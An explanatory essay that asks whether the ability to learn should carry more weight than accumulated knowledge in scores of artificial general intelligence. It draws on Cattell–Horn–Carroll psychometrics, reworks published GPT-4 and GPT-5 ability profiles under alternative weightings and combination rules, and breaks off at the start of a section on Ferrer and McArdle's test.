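# Should the ability to learn count for more than existing knowledge in definitions of AGI?

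## Whether the ability to learn should count for more than what is already known

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches a person's abilities across a wide range of intellectual work. Researchers do not agree on a more exact definition. Some define AGI by a list of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and general knowledge. They test a system on each ability and combine the results into an AGI score, where 100% stands for AGI. Each ability needs a weight, which is its share of the score. Whoever sets the weights has to decide whether abilities that help a system acquire other abilities should count for more than the knowledge and skill it already has.

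It is not obvious which of two hypothetical systems is closer to AGI. The first has read most of what people have written. It can draft contracts and explain protein folding, but it retains nothing new, so it forgets any correction by the next day. The second starts with about as much knowledge as a ten-year-old and learns quickly. After a week of bookkeeping lessons, it can keep a small firm's books, and it still can a year later.

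Some researchers are openly trying to build systems defined by their ability to learn. One is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence and who discussed his aims with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). According to a summary by the Marketing AI Institute, he wants a model that can learn to do every job in the economy, not one that already knows how. The model he describes would go to work and improve there as a new employee does. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his comparison with a "super intelligent 15 year old" and complains that leading figures in AI describe such machines without explaining how anyone would build them.

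Learning was part of the idea of AGI from early on. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel co-edited, which required AGI systems to learn to solve problems unknown to them at their creation. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts later definitions by what they treat as the achievement, such as the tasks a system performs, its profile on tests adapted from psychology, or (in François Chollet's definition) its efficiency at acquiring new skills. Aguilera Briones then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against each family of definitions.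 The claim held only under the task-performance definitions. One person did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts on particular systems may not last. But the definitions measure different quantities, so more data will not make them agree.

### The terms

Fluid reasoning (Gf) is the ability to solve new problems that learned methods alone cannot solve. People use it, for example, when they watch three rounds of an unfamiliar card game and work out why the winner won. Crystallized ability (Gc) is the knowledge and skill a person has acquired through experience and schooling, such as knowing the rules of bridge and how to bid. The psychologist Raymond Cattell drew this distinction, and *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* reports that the definitions have changed little since.

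Both belong to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a taxonomy of human abilities that psychologists derived by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. Most people who encounter it do so unknowingly, in a school psychologist's report that gives a child separate scores for vocabulary, puzzles and recall. The taxonomy has three levels, with general ability, or *g*, at the top. Below it are the broad abilities, including Gf and Gc, and below those are more than 80 narrow ones, such as deduction and associative memory. Sources differ on the number of broad abilities. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives about eight as typical, while *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* gives 17.

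A language model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion piece in Mint, explains that developers normally freeze them before release. After that, nothing the model reads changes them. The model can still improve at a task by using material in its current input, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model learns in context when a user pastes three of her old letters into a chat and asks for a fourth in the same style. If she opens a new chat without the letters, the model no longer has the style to work from.

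Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills during use without losing earlier ones. Mint gives the example of a law firm's model that would keep adjusting its parameters to learn from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to a junior's draft. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and that to behave robustly they would need to retain what they learn over time.

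### Reasoning well and retaining what is new

Fluid reasoning and memory for new information are different abilities, though both can be described as "the ability to learn". A person with severe amnesia may solve a hard puzzle and have no memory of it by the afternoon, while a person who struggles with puzzles may remember every customer's name. An argument for giving reasoning extra weight therefore does not by itself justify giving extra weight to long-term memory storage (MS), the ability to take in new information and keep it across sessions.

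Psychologists have also divided memory into separate abilities. Recent versions of CHC theory replace the single broad ability of long-term retrieval (Glr) with learning efficiency (Gl), roughly how well a person takes in and keeps new material, and retrieval fluency (Gr), how readily the person recalls stored material. A student who needs ten passes through a vocabulary list has a problem with learning efficiency, while one who learned a word last week but can't quite recall it has a problem with retrieval fluency. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* supports treating retrieval fluency as separate but questions the measurement and validity of learning efficiency. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the human evidence to machines, because learning efficiency is the CHC ability closest to what people mean when they say a machine should be able to learn.

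Storing information is also not enough for continual learning, and a system could pass many tests of storage with something like a good notebook. The blog essay *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A written log would fix that, but to get better at watering plants, the robot would have to draw general lessons from the log and change how it acts.

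### The ten-ability framework

The best-known attempt to turn CHC theory into an AGI score is Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They count a system as AGI if it is at least the equal of a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its thinking, and they divide that standard into ten abilities worth 10% each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
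- on-the-spot reasoning, their name for fluid reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval, which includes not making things up
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

The framework describes tasks but has no fixed set of questions, and anyone may grade a system against the descriptions with the best tests available. One reasoning task is to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on a series of guesses. To test storage, an evaluator might ask for a summary of the draft novel discussed yesterday, or for a balance sheet in a format the user explained earlier in the week. The original scoring put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for reasoning and none for storage, so real systems too can be much stronger in one ability than in the other.

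Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the ten abilities equally to prioritize breadth, and that other weightings could be reasonable. But equal weight for each ability does not mean equal weight for learning and knowledge. *Adding a Piece to the Puzzle?* describes how CHC theorists group general knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge as acquired knowledge. Those three abilities make up 30% of the score, while reasoning and storage together make up 20%. The division is rough, since a hard mathematics problem also takes reasoning.

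### The case for extra weight

The argument that learning-enabling abilities should count for more runs as follows:

1. Some abilities generate others.
2. An ability that generates others matters more to general intelligence than the abilities it generates.
3. So an AGI score should give it more weight.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the clearest case for giving more weight to the ability to learn. He compares a slow system, which can still reason and learn given time, with one that cannot store anything. The second may be fast and knowledgeable today, but it cannot build on experience, and he thinks it lacks something that general intelligence consists in. Equal weighting penalizes both failures equally. He adds that it is not a neutral default, because it amounts to a strong claim that all the abilities matter equally. Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of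 this when they warn that a system could score 90% with zero for storage and still suffer from a disabling "amnesia". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

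Premise 1 is a causal claim that is not part of CHC theory. The theory classifies abilities but does not explain why skills develop, a point *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* makes about mathematics. *The Role of Intelligence and Self-Concept for Teachers' Competence* mentions a hypothesis that higher-level abilities affect how people acquire lower-level ones. But fluid reasoning and crystallized ability are on the same level, so the hypothesis does not imply that one produces the other. The argument therefore needs Cattell's investment theory, according to which people build crystallized ability by applying fluid ability to learning over time.

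Reynolds also separates two relations that "generate" can cover. Storage is upstream of knowledge, which can't accumulate without it. Reasoning is central, meaning that halving it would impair mathematics, reading comprehension and planning at once. Compared with equal weights of 10% each, his illustrative weights raise reasoning to 14% and lower storage to 7%. He bases them mainly on how strongly each human ability correlates with *g*, and knowledge also correlates strongly, so his three acquired-knowledge domains together rise from 30% to 38%, while reasoning and storage together rise from 20% to 21%. He offers the numbers as a starting point and says that correlations are a stand-in for causal evidence nobody has yet. Even so, the most fully worked-out proposal for weighting by centrality gives most of the extra weight to knowledge.

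### The case for accumulated competence

The opposing argument takes the same form:

1. Systems do tasks with the knowledge and skill they have.
2. Knowledge and skill also make further learning possible.
3. So an AGI score should give accumulated competence at least as much weight as the ability to learn.

Cattell himself gives some support to premise 1. According to *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, he thought that peak performance depends mainly on fluid intelligence in childhood and adolescence, and on crystallized intelligence in adulthood. AGI is usually measured against adults. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with adults who have finished upper secondary school because, they argue, real-world situations call for knowledge and abilities that people typically hone through formal education. A very bright person who had never been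 to school would do badly against that standard.

Premise 2 weakens the opposing view more. A reader who knows no chemistry learns almost nothing from a chemistry paper, however quick she is, while a reader with a chemistry degree learns a lot from one reading. If that is right, knowledge is itself an ability that enables learning, and it should get some of whatever extra weight abilities get for generating others.

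The conclusion is still too strong. Knowledge that makes learning possible is of little use for learning if a system cannot retain what it learns. The well-read system in the example has the background for almost any course, but it would have to start the course again every morning. Premise 2 supports giving weight to knowledge combined with storage, which a sum of separate weights does not capture.

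### Three questions under one word

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Someone who needs a contract drafted this afternoon wants to know what a system can do now. That depends mostly on its static competence, the knowledge and skill it has when tested, and how it acquired them is irrelevant. The ability to learn matters only to the extent that drafting the contract requires learning something.

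An investor or a regulator may care more about what a system could learn to do than about what it can do now. That potential depends on how much time and teaching the system gets. *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* makes a similar distinction for people, relating fluid intelligence to potential and crystallized intelligence to the execution of potential. Suppose the fast learner scored zero on the three acquired-knowledge domains of the ten-ability framework and full marks on the other seven, for an AGI score of 70%. The well-read system, with full marks on everything except storage, would get 90%. After some years of study, the fast learner might reach 100%, while the other system would still be at 90%. Both initial scores would be correct, but they would rank the systems in the wrong order for anyone planning that far ahead.

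People also use the word "intelligence" differently. Some mean the rate at which a mind learns, others mean the range of things it can do, and no test result will prove either group wrong. Aguilera Briones cites the dispute that followed in 2023 when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as a sign of AGI.

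Both arguments shift from one of these questions to the other. The case for giving extra weight to the ability to learn starts from what abilities lead to over time, but ends with a recommendation about a score that Hendrycks and colleagues designed to compare a system's current abilities with an adult's. The case for accumulated competence starts from today's tasks, but ends with a rule that would also apply to judgements about the future. Psychologists who test people need not worry much about this, because an adult with a large vocabulary must have learned it, so her vocabulary score is decent evidence that she can learn more. The inference is much weaker for a language model with frozen parameters, because its knowledge came from training, which does not continue as the released model works.

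## How weights and combination rules change an AGI score

Two evaluators can agree on every test result and still publish different AGI scores for the same system, because they may weight the abilities differently or combine the results by different rules. The usual rule is a weighted sum, in which the evaluator multiplies the result on each ability by its weight and adds the products. A system that gets 70% on reasoning earns 7 points if reasoning has a weight of 10%, and 17.5 points if the weight is 25%.

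According to Aguilera Briones, definitions of AGI based on human psychology take their list of abilities from an established theory that AI researchers can't revise to suit themselves, but the researchers still choose the weights and the combination rule. Aguilera Briones argues that they should disclose those choices because they can change whether a system counts as AGI.

### The published profiles

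Hendrycks and colleagues published profiles of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
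| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| AGI score | 27% | 57% |

The gains were uneven. Mathematics rose from 4 points to full marks and reasoning from 0 to 7, while storage stayed at 0. Retrieval also stayed the same, with both models earning 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently and none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up answers.

The parts of each ability are weighted too. Of the 10 points for reasoning, 4 are for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. Adaptation, which means inferring a sorting rule from feedback, is the part of the reasoning test that most resembles learning. GPT-5 scored zero on it and so lost one point out of 100.

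In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only these two models. A month later, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, an organization of AGI researchers, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that he named no definition or test. The society's evidence on Astra includes ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which an agent must work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI challenge under on-the-spot reasoning, so a 2026 model may well do better than GPT-5 on that ability. But even full marks for reasoning would add only 3 points to GPT-5's total. The two profiles no longer represent the best systems, but they still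 show how weights affect a score.

### The same results under other weights

The rescored totals below are own arithmetic from the published profiles. Only the equal-weight row comes from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities 10% | 27% | 57% | 30 |
| Reasoning and storage 25% each, the other eight 6.25% each | 16.9% | 48.75% | 31.9 |
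| General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics 20% each, the other seven sharing 40% | 41.1% | 74% | 32.9 |
| Reynolds's illustrative weights | 29.8% | 63.9% | 34.1 |

GPT-5's 70% on reasoning, weighted at 25%, contributes 17.5 points to the 48.75% total. Storage adds nothing. The other eight abilities contributed 50 points when weighted at 10% each, so they contribute 31.25 at 6.25% each.

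GPT-5's score changes by about 25 points depending on whether the weights favour learning or knowledge, almost as much as the published gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the gap between the two models hardly changes, and no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 does at least as well on every ability. In a case like this, anyone who only wants to know whether one model improved on the other can ignore the weights.

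When each system is better at something, the weights decide which one scores higher. The well-read system lacks only storage, while the fast learner lacks only the three kinds of acquired knowledge. Under equal weights, the well-read system leads by 90% to 70%. With reasoning and storage at 25% each, the fast learner leads by 81.25% to 75%. Under the knowledge-heavy weights, the well-read system leads by 94.3% to 40%.

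The effect on the score also depends on which learning-enabling ability gets the extra weight. If reasoning alone had a weight of 25% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 59.2%, slightly more than its published score, because reasoning is one of its better abilities. If storage alone had 25%, GPT-5 would score 47.5%. The fall to 48.75% therefore comes entirely from GPT-5's poor storage. Saying that learning-enabling abilities should count for more doesn't determine whether GPT-5's score should go up or down unless one also specifies which abilities.

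Even with equal weighting, the score depends on how the evaluator divides up the abilities. Older versions of CHC theory treated storage and retrieval as one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined them too, averaging the two results and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61.1%. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for measuring how independently AI systems can operate, has a single memory axis that corresponds to working memory, storage and retrieval. Together, these three make up 30% of the ten-ability score.

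Leaving an ability out of a score gives it a weight of zero. The generality score in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) is a plain average over areas such as fluid and quantitative reasoning, each marked 0, 0.5 or 1. It excludes memory and processing speed, which belong to a separate evaluation in the same framework. Dropping speed and the three kinds of memory from the ten-ability framework would raise GPT-5's score to 76.7%. An evaluator who did this would appear to weight everything equally, but would have made a strong choice about how much learning counts.

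### Weights drawn from human correlations

Reynolds tries to replace these choices with evidence about how central each ability is. Storage, which knowledge depends on, has what he calls structural centrality. Reasoning has impact centrality, because damaging it would impair many other abilities. An ability has stabilizing centrality if improving it makes the system's performance more reliable. His example is better retrieval, which would reduce made-up answers.

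These can come apart. Processing speed may produce no other ability, yet a sharp loss of speed would hurt performance almost everywhere. Reynolds would like to measure impact and stability by experiment, but nobody can ethically switch off a person's long-term storage to see what else fails. For the time being he uses this formula:

weight = λ × (share of *g*-loadings) + (1 − λ) × (share of structural importance)

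A *g*-loading measures how strongly an ability correlates with general ability in people's test results. The share of structural importance is a judgement about which abilities depend on which. Reynolds divides each set of numbers by its total, so that each set and the final weights add up to 100%. He keeps λ between 0.6 and 0.9 because he thinks decades of test data deserve more trust than judgements about structure.

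This choice limits how much the causal argument can affect the result. In an invented example, if storage had 6% of the *g*-loadings and 25% of the structural importance, its weight would be 7.9% with λ at 0.9 and 13.6% with λ at 0.6. Structural importance can never determine more than 40% of the total weight across the ten abilities, however clear it is that one ability depends on another.

Reynolds's illustrative weights give storage only 7%, although he describes it as clearly upstream of durable knowledge. This may be partly because he splits one broad human ability into storage and retrieval, each weighted at 7%. Their combined 14% equals the weight for reasoning but is less than the 20% they had under equal weighting. The low weight for storage fits badly with the rest of his argument, because he counts storage among the central abilities and auditory processing among the peripheral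 ones, yet gives auditory processing 8%. A system with full marks for everything except storage would score 93% under his weights, compared with 90% under equal weights.

This also explains GPT-5's rise to 63.9%. The higher weights on general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics add 7.7 points, more than the net gain of 6.9. The extra weight on reasoning adds 2.8 points, and the model loses nothing when storage counts for less. Reynolds accepts that other teams could defend different weights and recommends publishing the equal-weight score next to a range of scores for different values of λ. That range would still understate the disagreement, since it leaves out weights based mainly on which abilities produce others.

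Correlations between people's test scores are poor evidence of which abilities contribute to which others. An ability may have a high *g*-loading because it is a product of the others. Vocabulary, for example, reflects years of reasoning, remembering and reading, so it would correlate with all three even if it contributed to none of them. An essential ability can also have a modest loading if nearly everyone has enough of it. Most people who take an intelligence test can remember tomorrow what happened today, so their results are weak evidence of how much else would fail if they couldn't, as GPT-5 can't. An evaluator who applies the human weights to language models assumes that abilities depend on one another in the same way in models as in people.

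Reynolds's plan for better weights is more promising. Developers could limit how much an AI system retains or how long it reasons, which nobody may do to a person, and measure the effect on its other abilities. He would add the results to the formula as a third term and choose the mix that best predicts performance in use. But a mix that predicts user satisfaction might not predict success on projects that last for months, so evaluators would still have to decide which outcome they want to predict.

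### Why a weighted sum cannot make an ability necessary

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. In a weighted sum, however, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A system that lacks only storage scores 90% under equal weights. Raising the weight for storage to 25% lowers the score to 75%, which still seems fairly high for a system that can't remember the previous day.

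An ability is necessary for reaching a given score only if its weight is larger than the gap between that score and 100%. Storage therefore needs a weight above 10% to stop the forgetful system from reaching 90%, and above 50% to stop it from reaching 50%. If storage has more than half the total weight, no other ability can also be necessary for reaching 50%. With ten abilities, no set of weights can make all of them necessary for a score of 90% or lower.

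If every ability has a positive weight, the choice of weights doesn't affect which systems score 100%, because a system needs full marks for every ability to reach that score. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as 100%, so strictly, their choice of weights affects only how far other systems still have to go. But people also attach meaning to lower scores. Reynolds proposes regulatory thresholds at 60%, 75% and 90%, and the weights matter a great deal in determining which systems reach them.

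A missing ability lowers the score much more under a geometric mean than under a weighted average. The evaluator raises each result to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results instead of adding them. Since anything multiplied by zero is zero, a system with no storage scores zero overall, however good its other abilities are. Reynolds uses a geometric mean to combine three measures of stability, including an index of how much taught material a system retains, because he thinks strength in the others cannot fully offset weakness in one. He does not use it for the AGI score itself.

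There are good reasons for that restraint. A geometric mean would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, hiding the progress between them. It is also very sensitive to results close to zero. With equal weights, a system with full marks elsewhere would score zero if it had 0% for storage and 63% if it had 1%. Raising storage from 1% to 100% would add only the remaining 37 points. An evaluator would therefore have to be very sure whether storage was 0% or 1% before publishing the score.

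Reynolds deals with this in his stability measure by replacing any zero with one-millionth, so that a noisy test cannot reduce the combined result to zero. With three measures, one at this floor and the other two perfect, the combined result is 1%, close enough to zero for his purpose. The same floor in a geometric mean of ten equally weighted abilities would give the forgetful system 25%. A smaller floor would give it less, so its score would depend on a number chosen for technical convenience.

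### Minimum requirements and profiles

A more direct way to make an ability necessary is to set a minimum score for it. An evaluator might call a system AGI only if it scores at least 90% overall and at least 70% for storage. The forgetful system would fail, and the evaluator wouldn't have to claim that storage is worth two or three times as much as mathematics. If Reynolds is right that a system without storage lacks something that general intelligence consists in, then storage is necessary, and a minimum score reflects that better than a larger weight does.

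Minimum requirements also have problems. Somebody must choose the minimum, and if it is 70%, a system that scores 69% fails while a nearly identical one that scores 71% passes. The chance of failing a system by mistake also grows with the number of requirements. Suppose a system is good enough on all ten abilities but has a 5% chance of failing each test by bad luck. If the errors are independent, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time. Repeated testing would help, but an error on any one test can still change the verdict, whereas errors partly cancel when scores are added.

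The consequences of passing also matter. For regulation, Reynolds proposes that a system trigger a safety review if it has a weighted score above 75%, high overall stability and good retention after three days, though he offers these numbers as templates. The forgetful system, with a weighted score of 93%, would escape the review because it retains nothing. Requiring retention makes sense when deciding whether to call a system AGI, but it makes less sense when deciding whether to check for danger, since a system may do harm with the knowledge it already has.

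Evaluators can also publish the separate results and leave them uncombined. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the profile together with the score, because "a simple summation can obscure critical failures in bottleneck capabilities." Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, go further in the cognitive framework they published in March 2026. They propose a profile with no total at all. It covers ten faculties:

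- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and inhibition
- problem solving
- social cognition

Evaluators would give the same tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues give three example patterns. A system below the human median on at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties probably performs well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

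The second pattern resembles a set of ten minimum requirements. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. The true figure is higher because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, but most people would still fall short on at least one. A system that passed would therefore be more evenly capable than the typical adult, even if it was only slightly above average on each faculty.

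DeepMind's framework also divides learning and knowledge differently, making learning a separate faculty and general knowledge one part of memory. An equal-weight average of the ten faculties, which Burnell and colleagues do not propose, would therefore give learning much more weight than the ten-ability score does. But the memory faculty covers both what a system already knows and how well it keeps new information, and evaluators must combine those results before they can place the system on the human scale. Burnell and colleagues say there are many ways to do this, including a simple aggregate and a statistical model of how hard each question is. If evaluators used a simple average and most of the questions were factual, a system that knows a great deal but cannot store new information could still score above the human median for memory. Publishing a profile avoids the need to weight the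 faculties against each other, but evaluators still have to weight the results within each faculty.

A profile also leaves readers to decide which abilities matter. A company choosing a system for one job can look at the abilities that job needs, but a profile works less well for a law or contract that depends on whether a system counts as AGI. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to performance in practice. Until they do, readers have little evidence for preferring one interpretation of a profile to another.

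### Counting learning twice

A system's knowledge comes at least partly from learning. If evaluators give the ability to learn extra weight because it produces knowledge, they seem to count the same achievement twice, as knowledge and as the ability to acquire it.

The objection has some merit when applied to reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that advanced mathematics problems require reasoning as well as mathematical ability, and that questions about other people's beliefs require knowledge as well as reasoning. A system that reasons well therefore already earns some of its mathematics marks through reasoning, and extra weight for reasoning would add to that credit.

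Extra weight for storage, by contrast, would not reward GPT-5 twice. GPT-5 has 9 points for general knowledge and none for storage, so its knowledge came from training, not from the ability that the storage tasks measure. Extra weight for storage might reward a future system twice if it learned most of what it knows while in use.

Extra weight for learning is justified only by knowledge and skill that the system may acquire later. Similarly, someone who buys a bakery can reasonably pay for the ovens as well as the bread on the shelves, because the ovens can bake more bread. Some tasks do need learning today, such as applying a correction from yesterday, but the ordinary weight on storage already covers those.

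A system's ability to learn is a better guide to how much that system will improve than to how capable its developer's next product will be. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the equal-weight score rose by 30 points while the storage score stayed at zero. OpenAI trained a new model, and customers who switched got a more capable system that still could not retain what they told it. Anyone who had used GPT-4's lack of storage to predict slow progress in OpenAI's models would have been wrong. But a firm that kept the same version of GPT-4 would have seen none of this improvement.

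Reynolds proposes a way to test bets of this kind. He predicts that if two systems have nearly equal total scores but clearly different stability, the more stable one will do better in use within six months, for instance by succeeding more often on long tasks. He says that if the two performed identically, his stability measures would add nothing to the ordinary score. He published the prediction without data.

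### How far ahead the score looks

The size of the bet depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose competence runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a system can do all of a job, and that a learner closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap each month. Its competence after *t* months is then

C(t) = 1 − (1 − C0)e^(−rt)

where C0 is its competence at the start and r is its learning rate. Take a learner that starts at 0.4 with r = 0.1 a month, so that it closes about a tenth of the remaining gap every month. It competes with a fixed system that stays at 0.9.

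| Months | Learner's competence | Learner's average since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The learner passes the fixed system after about 18 months, when its remaining gap has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.1. Its average since the start takes about 60 months to catch up, because the fixed system begins with a lead of 0.5 and the learner can never lead by more than 0.1. An employer should choose the learner if the priority is the quality of work in the third year, but the fixed system if it is all the work done over three years.

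These times depend heavily on the assumptions. Halving the learning rate doubles both of them. If the learner could never exceed 0.95, it would pass the fixed system after 24 months, but its average would take about 110 months to catch up. A real competitor's developer would probably replace it within five years. If a replacement at 0.95 arrived during the first two years, the learner would need about 25 months from its own start to pass it.

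The same equation shows why no single weight for learning can be right for every purpose. Over a period of T months, a system's average competence is

C0 + (1 − C0) × [1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)]

The first term is what the system can do at the start, and the rest is the credit for learning. Over 12 months, the learner that starts at 0.4 earns a credit of 0.25. A system with the same learning rate that starts at 0.9 earns only 0.04, because it has little left to learn. A weighted sum would give both systems the same number of points for their ability to learn, whether the user needed a system for a week or for ten years.

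A model of change over time can represent one ability producing another more directly than a weight can. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, reduce the ten abilities to two, fluid and crystallized, to study how using AI might affect people's thinking. Their equations include a parameter for how strongly fluid reasoning contributes to the growth of crystallized knowledge. Under some assumptions, weakening that contribution far enough removes the stable state in which people keep both abilities. They took this link from Cattell's investment theory, so their result shows what could follow if fluid reasoning produces knowledge but isn't evidence that it does.

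## Whether fluid reasoning produces knowledge in people

The case for giving fluid reasoning extra weight depends on it producing other abilities. The best-known version of this claim about people is Cattell's investment theory, which holds that they build knowledge by applying fluid reasoning to learning. Psychologists have tested the theory for decades. Some found the effect, some found no effect, and some found that knowledge improves reasoning at least as much as reasoning adds to knowledge.

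### What Cattell claimed

Cattell introduced the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" in a 1943 paper on testing the intelligence of adults. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) shows from the two men's letters that much of the idea came from Donald Hebb, a psychologist who studied brain injuries. One of Hebb's patients, R.M., had an operation on his right temporal lobe at 22 to stop his epileptic seizures. At 30, he scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests, better than about 93% of people. He scored below average on nonverbal tests and failed one completely. Hebb later proposed that a person may need intellectual power to find a better way of doing something, but not to keep using it.

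Cattell included the same sequence in his definition of crystallized ability, which he said consists of habits "long established in a particular field, originally through the operation of fluid ability". A child needs fluid reasoning to see why subtraction sometimes requires borrowing from the next column. Thirty years later she borrows without thinking, and could probably still do so if her reasoning had declined.

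In 1963, Cattell published a study of schoolchildren that he called a critical experiment. It tested whether fluid and crystallized ability are separate, not whether one produces the other. He set out the investment theory in full in his 1971 book on abilities. In the later edition, *Intelligence*, Cattell (1987) describes the book as an update on essentially the same basis.

In this theory, people invest their fluid ability and gain knowledge and skill in return. How much they gain also depends on their interest, their effort, and what their school and home give them to learn. Cattell held that a child's crystallized ability this year depends on the child's fluid ability and interest in school work last year. Two pupils with equal fluid ability may therefore end up with very different knowledge if one is bored by lessons or has none.

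Cattell thought that fluid ability rises until adolescence and then slowly declines, so a 60-year-old's vocabulary should reflect how well she reasoned at 15 or 30 more than how well she reasons now. A weak correlation between older people's knowledge and their present reasoning therefore does not count against the theory.

Psychologists state the theory in stronger and weaker forms. In the weaker form, differences in fluid ability partly cause differences in what people know. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, describe a stronger form, in which crystallized ability is merely the result of applying fluid ability to acquiring knowledge. The argument about AGI scores needs only the weaker form, but it supports only a little extra weight if fluid ability contributes little to knowledge.

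### What would count against the theory

In almost any large group, people who are good at puzzles tend to have larger vocabularies. The investment theory predicts this, but so do other theories. Reading widely might improve people's reasoning, or well-off parents might give their children both more practice at puzzles and more books. A correlation measured at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

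To separate these explanations, researchers have to test the same people more than once. Suppose they follow several thousand pupils with similar schooling and similar interest in it. If the better reasoners learn no more over the years than classmates who started with the same knowledge, Cattell's theory is wrong for pupils of that age. If early knowledge predicts gains in reasoning but early reasoning does not predict gains in knowledge, Cattell had cause and effect backwards.

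Researchers need to measure interest and schooling, or at least keep them similar across pupils. Otherwise a defender of the theory can explain away any negative result by saying that the pupils did not invest their ability.

Many of the tests use a latent change model. In words, the change in a person's knowledge depends on how much she already knew and how well she reasoned at the previous test. In symbols:

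Gc(t) − Gc(t−1) = α + β × Gc(t−1) + γ × Gf(t−1) + e(t)

Here α is the change everyone shares, β is the effect of earlier knowledge, γ is the effect of earlier fluid reasoning and e(t) is the change the model doesn't explain. The model is "latent" because researchers estimate each ability from what several tests have in common, which reduces the effect of luck on any one test. β can be negative, for example when pupils who already know most of the words on a vocabulary test have little left to gain.

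The investment theory requires γ to be positive. If γ is 0.2, and two pupils have the same vocabulary score but one scores 10 points higher on reasoning, the model predicts that that pupil will gain 2 more points on vocabulary by the next test.

A second equation does the same for reasoning:

Gf(t) − Gf(t−1) = α′ + β′ × Gf(t−1) + δ × Gc(t−1) + e′(t)

If knowledge helps reasoning grow, δ is positive. Researchers call γ and δ coupling parameters because they link the growth of one ability to the level of the other.

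The model is better evidence than a single correlation, but it does not prove causation. A good primary school could raise a child's reasoning by age nine and her knowledge by age eleven, which would make γ positive even if reasoning had contributed nothing to her knowledge. Jolakoski and colleagues also warn that the estimates are sensitive to people dropping out, to tests that measure slightly different things at different ages, and to the choice of equations. They cite simulations in which the analysis showed a benefit from taking a test twice when it ignored differences between generations, even though researchers had built in no such benefit.

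### Ferrer and McArdle's test

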